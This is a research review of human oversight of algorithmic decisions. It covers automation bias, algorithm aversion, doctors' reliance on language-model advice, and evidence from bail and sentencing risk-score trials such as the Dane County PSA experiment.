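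Two papers from 2018 are common starting points. Binns and colleagues found that people objected to statistical inference itself as a basis for decisions about them, and saw full automation as impersonal and dehumanising. Lee asked people to rate the fairness of workplace decisions described as made by either a manager or an algorithm. They rated the two as equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but rated the algorithm as less fair for tasks that seemed to need human judgement, such as hiring.

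Most later comparisons that Yurrita and colleagues reviewed also found that people consider human decision-makers fairer. This is partly because people expect a human to consider things that numbers leave out, and partly because they think a human would be easier to persuade. People have good reason to want a decision-maker they can persuade, but that person would not necessarily be fair to everybody else.

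Fairness ratings also depend on what people learn about the process. Explanations lead people to rate an organisation higher on how fairly it informs them, and higher ratings on this are associated with higher ratings of overall fairness. People also rate a decision as fairer when it rests on facts they consider relevant. Researchers have found no evidence that people care whether an organisation built its algorithm itself or outsourced the work.

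Fewer studies compare full automation with an algorithm combined with a human, and their results conflict. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a human supervised every algorithmic decision. In an earlier one by Yurrita's team, a human checked only the cases in which the algorithm was unsure. Neither arrangement was rated significantly fairer than full automation. Nagtegaal, however, found that people could consider the procedure fairer for simple tasks when a human evaluated the algorithm's output.

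### When an official has the final say

For the first study in their 2025 paper, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who let out homes to tourists, in July and August 2023. They asked about a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not deployed, to help find illegal holiday lets. Nineteen judged the system's competence partly by whether a civil servant was involved. Twenty cared about the grounds for the decision and wanted to know which rule an owner had broken. One asked how having "a 35 m2 apartment" could prove anything.

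The researchers then tested these ideas in an online experiment with 223 people, who each read one of eight versions of a similar scenario. In half of the versions, the city sent a warning letter based on the AI's output alone. In the other half, a civil servant evaluated the output and decided whether to send the letter. The researchers also varied whether the AI calculated a probability or checked fixed conditions, and whether it used public registers or camera footage.

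Only the civil servant made a clear difference. When the official made the decision, participants rated the fairness of the process about 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale, and they also rated the decision-maker's competence, goodwill and integrity higher. The official's presence accounted for about 32% of the variation in ratings of competence, 24% for integrity and 18% for goodwill. Average goodwill ratings were still negative in both cases (−0.49 with the official and −1.68 without, on a scale from −3 to 3), so people seem to have seen the official as less uncaring than the machine rather than as kind.

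Fixed conditions did not significantly improve integrity ratings, despite what 20 of the 21 interviewees had said. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect might depend on where the data came from, but the result (p = 0.04) would not have met the stricter threshold of 0.007 that the researchers set for their main tests. Something can matter to people when an interviewer asks about it but have little effect on their ratings when they see only one version.

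Participants' ratings of competence and integrity were also linked to their ratings of fairness. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point for competence was associated with 0.42 more points for fairness, and each extra point for integrity with 0.63 more. The link with goodwill was not significant. These links are weaker evidence than the effect of the official, because the researchers assigned the official at random but did not assign participants' opinions. Someone who generally approves of the scheme may give high ratings throughout, and participants who agreed with the city's rental policy did rate the decision-maker's integrity higher.

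The experiment shows that people respond to an official having the final say, but it does not show which qualities the official needs, because the researchers did not vary the official's training, workload or readiness to disagree with the AI. They suggest that earlier experiments found no effect because the human mostly monitored the algorithm, whereas in this one a civil servant made the decision. This explanation is plausible, but the earlier experiments also measured people's reactions differently, and this one did not compare the two roles directly.

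### Why a decision that feels fair can be wrong

Participants in Yurrita and colleagues' experiment never learned whether the warning letters went to the right addresses, so the rise in their fairness ratings can't be evidence of accuracy.

People affected by a real decision know more, but only about their own case. In the example of a thousand claims, an official might listen politely to all 135 flagged claimants and then refuse every one. Many might feel that they had a fair hearing, yet 95 of the refusals would be wrong. The ten people whose fraud the tool missed would have no reason to complain. People also tend to judge a decision more kindly when it goes their way, which is why Yurrita and colleagues wrote their scenario about somebody else.

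A feeling of unfairness doesn't prove an error either, since some of the 40 people whose fraud the tool detected may resent being caught. But a complaint can still be a good reason to check the record, because a claimant may know something that isn't available to the tool or the official, such as that the agency's address for her is out of date.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review article, warns that the mere presence of a human may make people trust an AI system more without improving its decisions. In its example, hospital doctors approve treatment plans written by an AI. Patients may assume that the doctor can explain or change a plan, even if the doctor can do neither.

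The evidence that involving a human increases trust is fairly good but not uniform. In-Mind cites a growing number of studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI when a human was involved, and Yurrita and colleagues found similar results. The two experiments that found no significant difference suggest that mentioning a supervisor isn't enough, and that people may need to believe the human really decides.

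Whether human oversight improves accuracy depends on how well the person can tell good outputs from bad ones. In-Mind imagines an AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. Out of 100 diagnoses, the doctors improve the result only if they correct more of the AI's 10 mistakes than they add by overruling its 90 correct answers. In-Mind argues that people often fail at this, but also cites cases in which human oversight reduced the risks.

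In-Mind takes its evidence on trust and on accuracy from separate studies, which involved different people and tasks. To test its warning directly, researchers would have to process the same cases with and without a human, count the errors and ask the affected people how much they trust the decisions. Until then, the warning is a reasonable inference from two bodies of research rather than an experimental finding.

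## When do people follow an algorithm's advice, and when do they override it?

An operator can improve on an algorithm only by *overriding* it, which means departing from its recommendation. Researchers have found that people do this too rarely in some experiments, where they accept outputs that the evidence in front of them contradicts, and too often in others, where they reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

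### Measuring how far people follow advice

When the advice is a number, researchers usually ask people for an estimate, show them the advice and ask again. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

If a judge first puts a defendant's risk of rearrest at 30%, sees an algorithm's estimate of 60% and settles on 45%, she has moved 15 of a possible 30 points, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it outright. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice.

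The weight also doesn't show whether moving was a good idea, which depends on how accurate the two estimates are. If their errors are independent and neither estimate tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate mixture gives the advice a weight of

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{own}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{own}}+\sigma^2_{\text{advice}}}$$

where σ² is the average squared error of each. Advice as accurate as the judge's own estimate deserves a weight of 0.5, and advice with half her average squared error deserves two-thirds.

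*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer et al., 2023) proposed two rates for decisions that are a choice between options rather than a number. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person switches to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. Somebody who follows all advice scores 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, and somebody who ignores all advice scores the reverse. *Appropriate reliance*, following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, requires high values on both.

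Neither rate covers cases where the person and the advice are both wrong, although the person may still reach the right answer after thinking again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes this pair of rates as one of three main approaches and notes that little research examines whether the approaches are valid across fields.

A change that makes people more likely to follow correct advice can also make them less likely to reject wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations switched to correct advice more often than people who saw feature-based explanations, but they rejected wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

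### Accepting an output that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* by having students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some students had a computer that alerted them to events and recommended responses. The computer was usually right but sometimes missed an event or recommended the wrong response, while the gauges were always accurate.

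Students who relied on a computer noticed about 59% of the events it missed, while students without one noticed about 97% of the same events. Psychologists call it an error of omission when someone overlooks a problem because the computer didn't flag it. Students with the computer also made errors of commission, following recommendations that the gauges and their own training contradicted.

Radiologists make similar mistakes, as Dratsch and colleagues found in a 2023 experiment on mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, and made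 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare results after wrong suggestions with results after correct ones, rather than with results when no suggestion was given, so part of the gap may come from losing helpful advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. A radiologist who has just seen ten correct suggestions also has some reason to trust the next one, particularly if the image is unclear, so some of these mistakes were reasonable.

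*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared how nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. On half of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Among moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each level had only three readers, so the figures for experts could reflect the habits of one or two people.

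People still often fail to override wrong advice from newer AI systems. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice in 40% of trials when it came without an explanation and in about 38% when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Giving up on an algorithm after a mistake

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. The best-known experiments are in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In one, participants used application data to forecast how well business students would do. Some participants first saw how a statistical model had performed on other students. Everyone then chose whether to have their bonus depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

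About two-thirds of the participants who had not seen the model's results chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Many rejected it even after seeing that its errors were smaller than their own. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

However, participants had to either accept the model's forecast as it was or reject it; they could not use it as a starting point and adjust it. The experiment therefore shows how willing people are to hand over a decision after seeing mistakes, not how much weight they would give the advice if they kept control.

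Operators who keep control do seem to combine the algorithm's advice with their own judgement. This was the most common response among the frontline public officials whom Snow (2021) interviewed about their algorithmic tools for *From satisficing to artificing*. Ignoring the tool was the next most common, and simply deferring to it was rare. But these were the officials' own accounts, and few professionals would tell an interviewer that they simply defer to a computer. The radiologists in the mammography experiment might also have said that they combined the AI's suggestion with their own reading.

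### Preferring the algorithm to other people

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite of algorithm aversion, with people relying more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, about 200 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some believed the advice came from an algorithm, and the others believed it came from other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 in the first group and 0.30 in the second. Both groups received the same advice, so the difference must come from the label.

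The preference for the algorithm was weaker when people chose between its estimate and their own than when they chose between its estimate and another person's. This helps to reconcile the result with the aversion experiment, in which participants compared the model with themselves, because people tend to give their own opinion extra weight whoever the adviser is. Logg and colleagues' participants also hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes.

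In another experiment, national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their work gave less weight to algorithmic advice than laypeople did. Because the advice was good, discounting it made their forecasts less accurate.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow an algorithm selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made decisions about teachers. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, made by either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it.

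The first experiment, with 605 people, found no sign that participants followed the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern researchers call *selective adherence*. The pattern was no stronger for the algorithm than for the expert, so the algorithm did not cause the prejudice, though participants could use its prediction to justify acting on it.

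The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence, although an earlier experiment had found it in a sample of the public. The third took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the earlier participants weren't civil servants, and the experiment can't show whether the scandal or the participants' occupation explains the different result.

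### Who gets the blame

A judge may believe that a defendant is safe to release and still hesitate, because the press will blame the judge if the defendant commits a crime. Most of these experiments miss this because they treat following advice as a matter of belief.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies how a recommendation can change this calculation. Kentucky used the same checklist to score defendants from March 2011 to June 2013. Court officers added up the points and could tell judges whether the risk of rearrest or a missed court date was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override this recommendation by giving a reason over the phone, even one as short as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

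The recommendation contained no new information about the defendant, since judges could already learn the risk level. If judges cared only about the prediction, their decisions should not have changed. Albright's alternative is that they also weigh the cost to their own reputation. In her model, a judge demands money bail when

$$P(\text{misconduct})\times c_{\text{misconduct}} > P(\text{detention})\times c_{\text{detention}}$$

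The left side is the expected cost to the judge of releasing the defendant without money bail. The right side is the expected cost of demanding it, which arises when the defendant can't pay and stays in jail.

Suppose a released defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the judge would lose 10 units of reputation if it happened. Money bail has a 50% chance of leading to detention, in which case the judge would lose 3 units. The expected loss is 2 units for release and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge demands money. If some of the blame for misconduct would fall on the recommendation, and the judge would lose only 6 units instead of 10, the expected loss from release falls to 1.2. The judge then releases the same defendant, even though the predicted risk hasn't changed.

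Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. Before the law, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges waived money bail in only 32%. After the law, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 50% relative to high-risk cases, which received no recommendation.

The law also made discussing the risk level compulsory, which could explain part of the increase. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases where they had not, she attributes an increase of 30–40% to the recommendation itself, for cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, although a "low risk" rating would hardly have surprised a judge in these cases.

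This is good evidence that a recommendation changes decisions. It is weaker evidence that fear of blame is the reason, because Albright infers that from the pattern of decisions and did not measure what judges feared. Judges may have complied because the legislature had stated a policy, or because demanding money bail now required them to give a reason. Albright also cites a theoretical paper by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) in which recommendations change what decision-makers want as well as what they believe.

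Lenient mistakes draw more blame than harsh ones because they are easier to see. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, a bad release becomes visible when the defendant is rearrested, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Nor can anyone observe whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. Operators who want to avoid criticism therefore have a reason to be harsh, and an algorithm's lenient recommendation gives them some protection from blame if they follow it.

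A harsh output has the opposite effect. Albright quotes a school therapist on overriding a warning about a student: "you're just going to let them go?" In immigration cases, a 2024 study by Hausman found that release rates fell by 50% after the US authorities removed release recommendations from their algorithm. But the algorithm's predictions changed at the same time, so the removal may not explain the whole fall.

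### Doctors with language models

Language models write fluently and often give reasons, which could make their mistakes more convincing than a wrong rating on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o and conventional resources. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three of the cases.

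Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group also named the correct diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% in the second. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the doctors with faulty advice got the other three right about

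$$2\times 76.1\%-90.5\%\approx 62\%$$

of the time. So the errors did real damage, but the doctors did not simply copy them. NEJM Clinician, which summarised the trial, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of those who avoided its errors may never have looked at them. No group worked without AI, and the trial therefore doesn't show whether faulty advice is worse than none.

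In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded doctors' answers before showing them the advice, so they could calculate both reliance rates. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer from CORA, a language model that cites medical texts, and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

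When the doctors were wrong and CORA was right, they switched in 110 of 171 cases, or 64.3%. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they stood firm in 31 of 48, or 64.6%. Those averages conceal large differences:

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

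The doctors were checking the evidence, as a careful operator should, but the check often misled them. A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer without establishing it. However, the lower row covers only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which passages seemed convincing. A doctor who already doubted their own answer may have been more easily convinced by the passages, in which case the doubt caused both the rating and the switch.

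Doctors can also fail to use a language model's good advice. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own.

All of these doctors worked on written cases or exam questions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the clinical notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors. This is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot's advice wholesale, but they could still have accepted a few serious mistakes, because a small number of bad decisions would hardly change the overall style and content of the notes.

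### What reconciles the findings

A person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, because researchers define them by different comparisons. Suppose an official accepts obviously wrong advice in 40% of cases when it comes from an algorithm and in 50% when it comes from a colleague. She shows automation bias because she accepts advice that the evidence contradicts, and algorithm aversion because she accepts it less often from an algorithm than from a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in the sense of a preference for the algorithm over a human expert. That doesn't contradict the cockpit experiment, which compared people who had a computer with people who had none.

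The task also matters. Guessing a weight has a correct answer that an algorithm might know. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, which matches Lee's finding that people thought algorithms less fair at hiring than at scheduling. People also defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A caseworker can look up a claimant's address in a minute but can't recalculate a fraud score, and so may defer most when a mistake is hardest to find.

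Experts are less likely to be swayed by an algorithm's advice, whether it is right or wrong. The most experienced readers of scans were best at resisting false suggestions, while the professional forecasters studied by Logg and colleagues lost accuracy by discounting good advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, likewise reports that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. An experiment that focuses on wrong advice will make experts look better than they are, because it doesn't measure the accuracy they lose by rejecting good advice.

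There is less evidence on the effect of stakes. Participants in laboratory experiments risk at most a small bonus, while a judge may lose an election. Albright's results suggest that higher stakes don't simply make people more careful, because people may follow a recommendation to protect themselves, whether or not they think it is right. The harm to the defendant and the risk to the judge are separate stakes, and a judge may respond to either.

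Feedback has the clearest effect in the experiments. People who watched a model make mistakes stopped using it, and radiologists who had just seen ten correct suggestions accepted wrong ones. People at work rarely get such complete feedback. A judge, for example, sees mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions, so an algorithm that makes both errors equally often will look too lenient to her. Over time she could stop trusting its recommendations to release people while still trusting its warnings.

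## Are decisions better when a person decides with a score?

A judge can follow a score closely and still decide no better than before, because the score may be wrong or may add nothing to what she already knew. Whether researchers find that the score helps depends on what they compare her decisions with.

### Three comparisons

Whether a score improves a person's decisions depends on whether the comparison is with the person alone or the algorithm alone. Suppose a caseworker alone gets 70 of 100 cases right and a tool alone gets 80. When she sees the tool's recommendations, she overrides 15 of them, correcting 5 mistakes and spoiling 10 correct answers, so she gets 75 right. The tool improved her decisions, but the agency would have got more cases right by following the tool every time.

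Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organise their 2026 review around similar distinctions and warn that the result of one comparison doesn't determine the result of another. A tool may predict better than judges but have no effect on their decisions because they disregard it.

### Why court and agency records mislead

Comparing judges with an algorithm by looking at what happened to defendants is difficult, because court records don't include what jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, and it affects records on loans and hiring too.

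One remedy is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) did this in a simulation for Virginia, but acknowledged that if judges jail people partly for reasons missing from the database, such as a threat made in court, the jailed defendants may be more dangerous than released defendants with identical records. An algorithm that would release them would then look safer than it is.

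Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found a better way to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges differ in leniency and receive cases more or less at random. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80%, the first judge's extra releases can be used to estimate how people jailed only by the second judge tend to behave when released. This comparison doesn't cover people whom even the most lenient judges jail, so the researchers tried several assumptions about them.

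In a simulation of bail decisions, a machine-learning algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Most of the "crime" counted was missed court dates. The judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk people facing a minor charge and too harsh with low-risk people facing a serious one. A model trained only to imitate the judges also did better than they did, presumably because it copied their usual practice without their inconsistencies.

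These are large gains, but no judge had used the algorithm. The simulation compares an algorithm alone with people alone, and assumes that the court would carry out every recommendation. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the judges' decisions where they made such mistakes improved the results, but whether replacing all of their decisions did so depended on how one weighs crime against detention.

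Those weights matter because decision-makers often have aims other than prediction. A judge may imprison someone for a serious crime even if that person is unlikely to reoffend, and it would be wrong to count this as a bad forecast. Researchers call this the *omitted payoff problem*. It is smaller for bail than for sentencing, because bail law usually directs judges to consider a few risks, while a sentence also has to punish and deter.

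### The trial in Wisconsin

The best evidence on judges comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran the first randomised trial of a modern risk score in real bail hearings, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout only if the number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The printout showed the defendant's scores on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the criminal history behind them and a recommendation from the county's own grid.

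The judge then chose between a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) and cash bail, which the defendant has to deposit before release. The judge also always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The percentages below are calculated from counts in Imai and colleagues' paper and in the 2024 preprint of a second analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

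| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Defendant missed a hearing | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in three-quarters of the cases in which it was visible, which could pass for deference. But the judge also agreed with it in 70% of the cases in which it was hidden. Only the difference, 5.6 percentage points, reflects the printout's influence. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the tool, but this is the rate for judges who could not see it.)

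When the judge saw the recommendation and overrode it, the decision was usually more lenient. The judge chose a signature bond 162 times when the recommendation was to demand cash, and demanded cash 70 times when the recommendation was a signature bond.

Similar totals for crime and missed hearings don't prove that the decisions were equally good, because the judge could have made better choices about some defendants and worse choices about others. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) therefore counted mistakes, which they defined by what each defendant would do if given a signature bond. A false negative is someone who offends on a signature bond, and a false positive is someone who has to post cash but would not have offended on a signature bond.

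False positives are invisible, because nobody saw these defendants on a signature bond. But random assignment makes the *difference* between the two groups measurable. About the same share of each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Some of these people received one, and the records show that they did not offend. The rest are the false positives. If the visible part is larger in one group, the invisible part must be smaller by the same amount:

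$$\text{FP}_{\text{shown}}-\text{FP}_{\text{withheld}}=\text{TN}_{\text{withheld}}-\text{TN}_{\text{shown}}$$

FP is the share of all cases in a group that are false positives, and TN (true negatives) is the share in which the defendant got a signature bond and did not offend.

In Imai and colleagues' data on new criminal activity, the judge made 1.7 percentage points fewer mistakes with the score than without it, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. False negatives were 21.3% of cases with the score and 22.4% without it. True negatives were 53.1% with the score and 52.4% without it, which implies that false positives were about 0.7 points lower with the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for defendants' characteristics and also found no significant improvement, nor any sign that seeing the recommendation helped the judge override it correctly.

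The trial's interim data make a large improvement unlikely, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out a moderate gain or a moderate loss.

### Would the score have done better alone?

A judge decided bail in every Dane County case, but clerks also calculated the PSA's recommendation for each one, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could ask what would have happened if the court had always followed it. When the judge's decision matches the recommendation, the outcome is the same either way, so only disagreements affect the comparison. Among the cases where the judge worked without the score, there were 195 in which the PSA recommended cash and the judge chose a signature bond, and the records show how those defendants behaved. In another 89, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge chose cash, so nobody knows how the defendants would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers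 calculated the best and worst possible results for these cases, which gave a range rather than a single figure.

Even with this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have produced clearly more false positives than the judge, without significantly reducing false negatives. The judge is the better choice if an unnecessary demand for cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as heavily as a release followed by a new offence. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. The PSA was not clearly preferable at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

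This result partly reflects the county's threshold rather than the score. The grid recommended cash in 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25%. If both errors count equally, cash is justified only for defendants who are more likely than not to offend on a signature bond. Few defendants are that risky, since only about 28% of the whole group had new criminal activity. A grid that used the same nine factors but recommended cash less often would have produced fewer false positives. Judges who override a recommendation because it is too strict for their court may be correcting a policy, even if they predict no better than the tool.

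Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model from 2024, and asked it to decide whether to require cash bail. It also imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Newer models are much more capable, but their results would depend on how they weigh the two errors as well as on how well they predict. A model given only the criminal history and age would also lack the police officer's account, which the judge read.

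The researchers looked for a rule that would show the judge the PSA only when it helps. The rule they found was to show it only when the scores were fairly high and the violence flag was set. They estimated that this would lower the rate of mistakes by one percentage point.

### Why a score might change decisions but not outcomes

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's final results, which cover all of the cases rather than only the first year's. The printout moved decisions toward its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the score was visible and 58% when it was not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But the rate of new criminal activity was 28% with the score and 27% without it, and missed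 hearings, violence and days in jail did not change significantly.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where defendants with low and high scores for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. The comparison covers only defendants who spent at least a day out of jail, which leaves out some of those the court thought riskiest, but the similar rates are still evidence against the tool's accuracy.

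The other explanation is that few defendants' behavior depends on the bail decision. Imai and colleagues had pointed out that some defendants will offend whatever the judge decides, some will never offend, and some will offend only if the judge is lenient. A stricter decision prevents crime only in the last group. Griffin and colleagues estimate that about 5% of defendants were in that group, so even perfect predictions could have prevented misconduct by only about 50 in every 1,000. Perfect predictions could still have spared many of the other 950 unnecessary cash bail, but the number of days in jail did not fall either.

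The same judge alternated between cases with and without the score, and could have applied lessons from the printouts to cases without them, which would shrink the measured difference. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They show that trials which switch the assistance on and off from case to case give biased estimates when people come to trust the tool too much, grow tired of its alerts, or gradually learn when it is right. Imai and colleagues tested for effects carrying over from one case to the next and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect them.

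Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning the tool by decision-maker rather than by case. Some decision-makers would always have the tool, some would never have it, and the rest would start or stop using it at different times. This would separate the effect of first seeing a recommendation from that of getting used to it, and would show whether people decide worse once they lose the tool. This design needs many decision-makers, which a single county court doesn't have.

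Dane County decided to provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody four years before the final report on its randomized trial. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a December 2019 memo, announced that the county would print the PSA for all of these defendants from 3 January 2020, rather than for only half.

### Kentucky and Virginia

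A 2011 Kentucky law substantially changed bail decisions but only slightly increased the share of defendants who were released, according to a study of more than a million cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018). Albright also found that the law's recommendations made judges much more willing to waive money bail. Releases could still rise only slightly because some defendants would have paid their bail anyway. The change in bail decisions faded as judges returned to their old habits, while missed hearings and crime before trial rose slightly.

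Stevenson and Doleac compared sentencing in Virginia before and after the state introduced a tool that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. In response to the tool, judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but neither imprisonment nor reoffending clearly fell overall. Judges often departed from the tool's advice, and according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi its influence declined over time.

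The judges were more lenient than the tool advised towards some defendants, depending on their age, employment and marital status, and they also departed from its advice along racial lines. Some of this was probably deliberate. Youth predicts reoffending, so it raises a defendant's risk score, but many judges regard it as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that following every recommendation would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. The legislature had intended roughly this tradeoff, but much of it did not happen because the judges departed from the recommendations.

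Older before-and-after studies look more encouraging. A meta-analysis of 22 of them by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37% and the odds of reoffending by 15%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts often introduce a tool as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, so the change measured over time can include the effects of the whole effort. The trial in Wisconsin avoided this problem and found no such gains.

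### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Some judges can make good overrides even if the average judge does not. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied a bail system that assigns cases to judges at random, which made it possible to estimate how each judge's overrides compared with the algorithm's own choices. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than if they had picked the cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

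The researchers then collected facts from the case files that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances and where the defendant lived. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that these facts helped predict the successful judges' decisions but not the other judges' decisions. The successful judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of whether they would offend or miss court.

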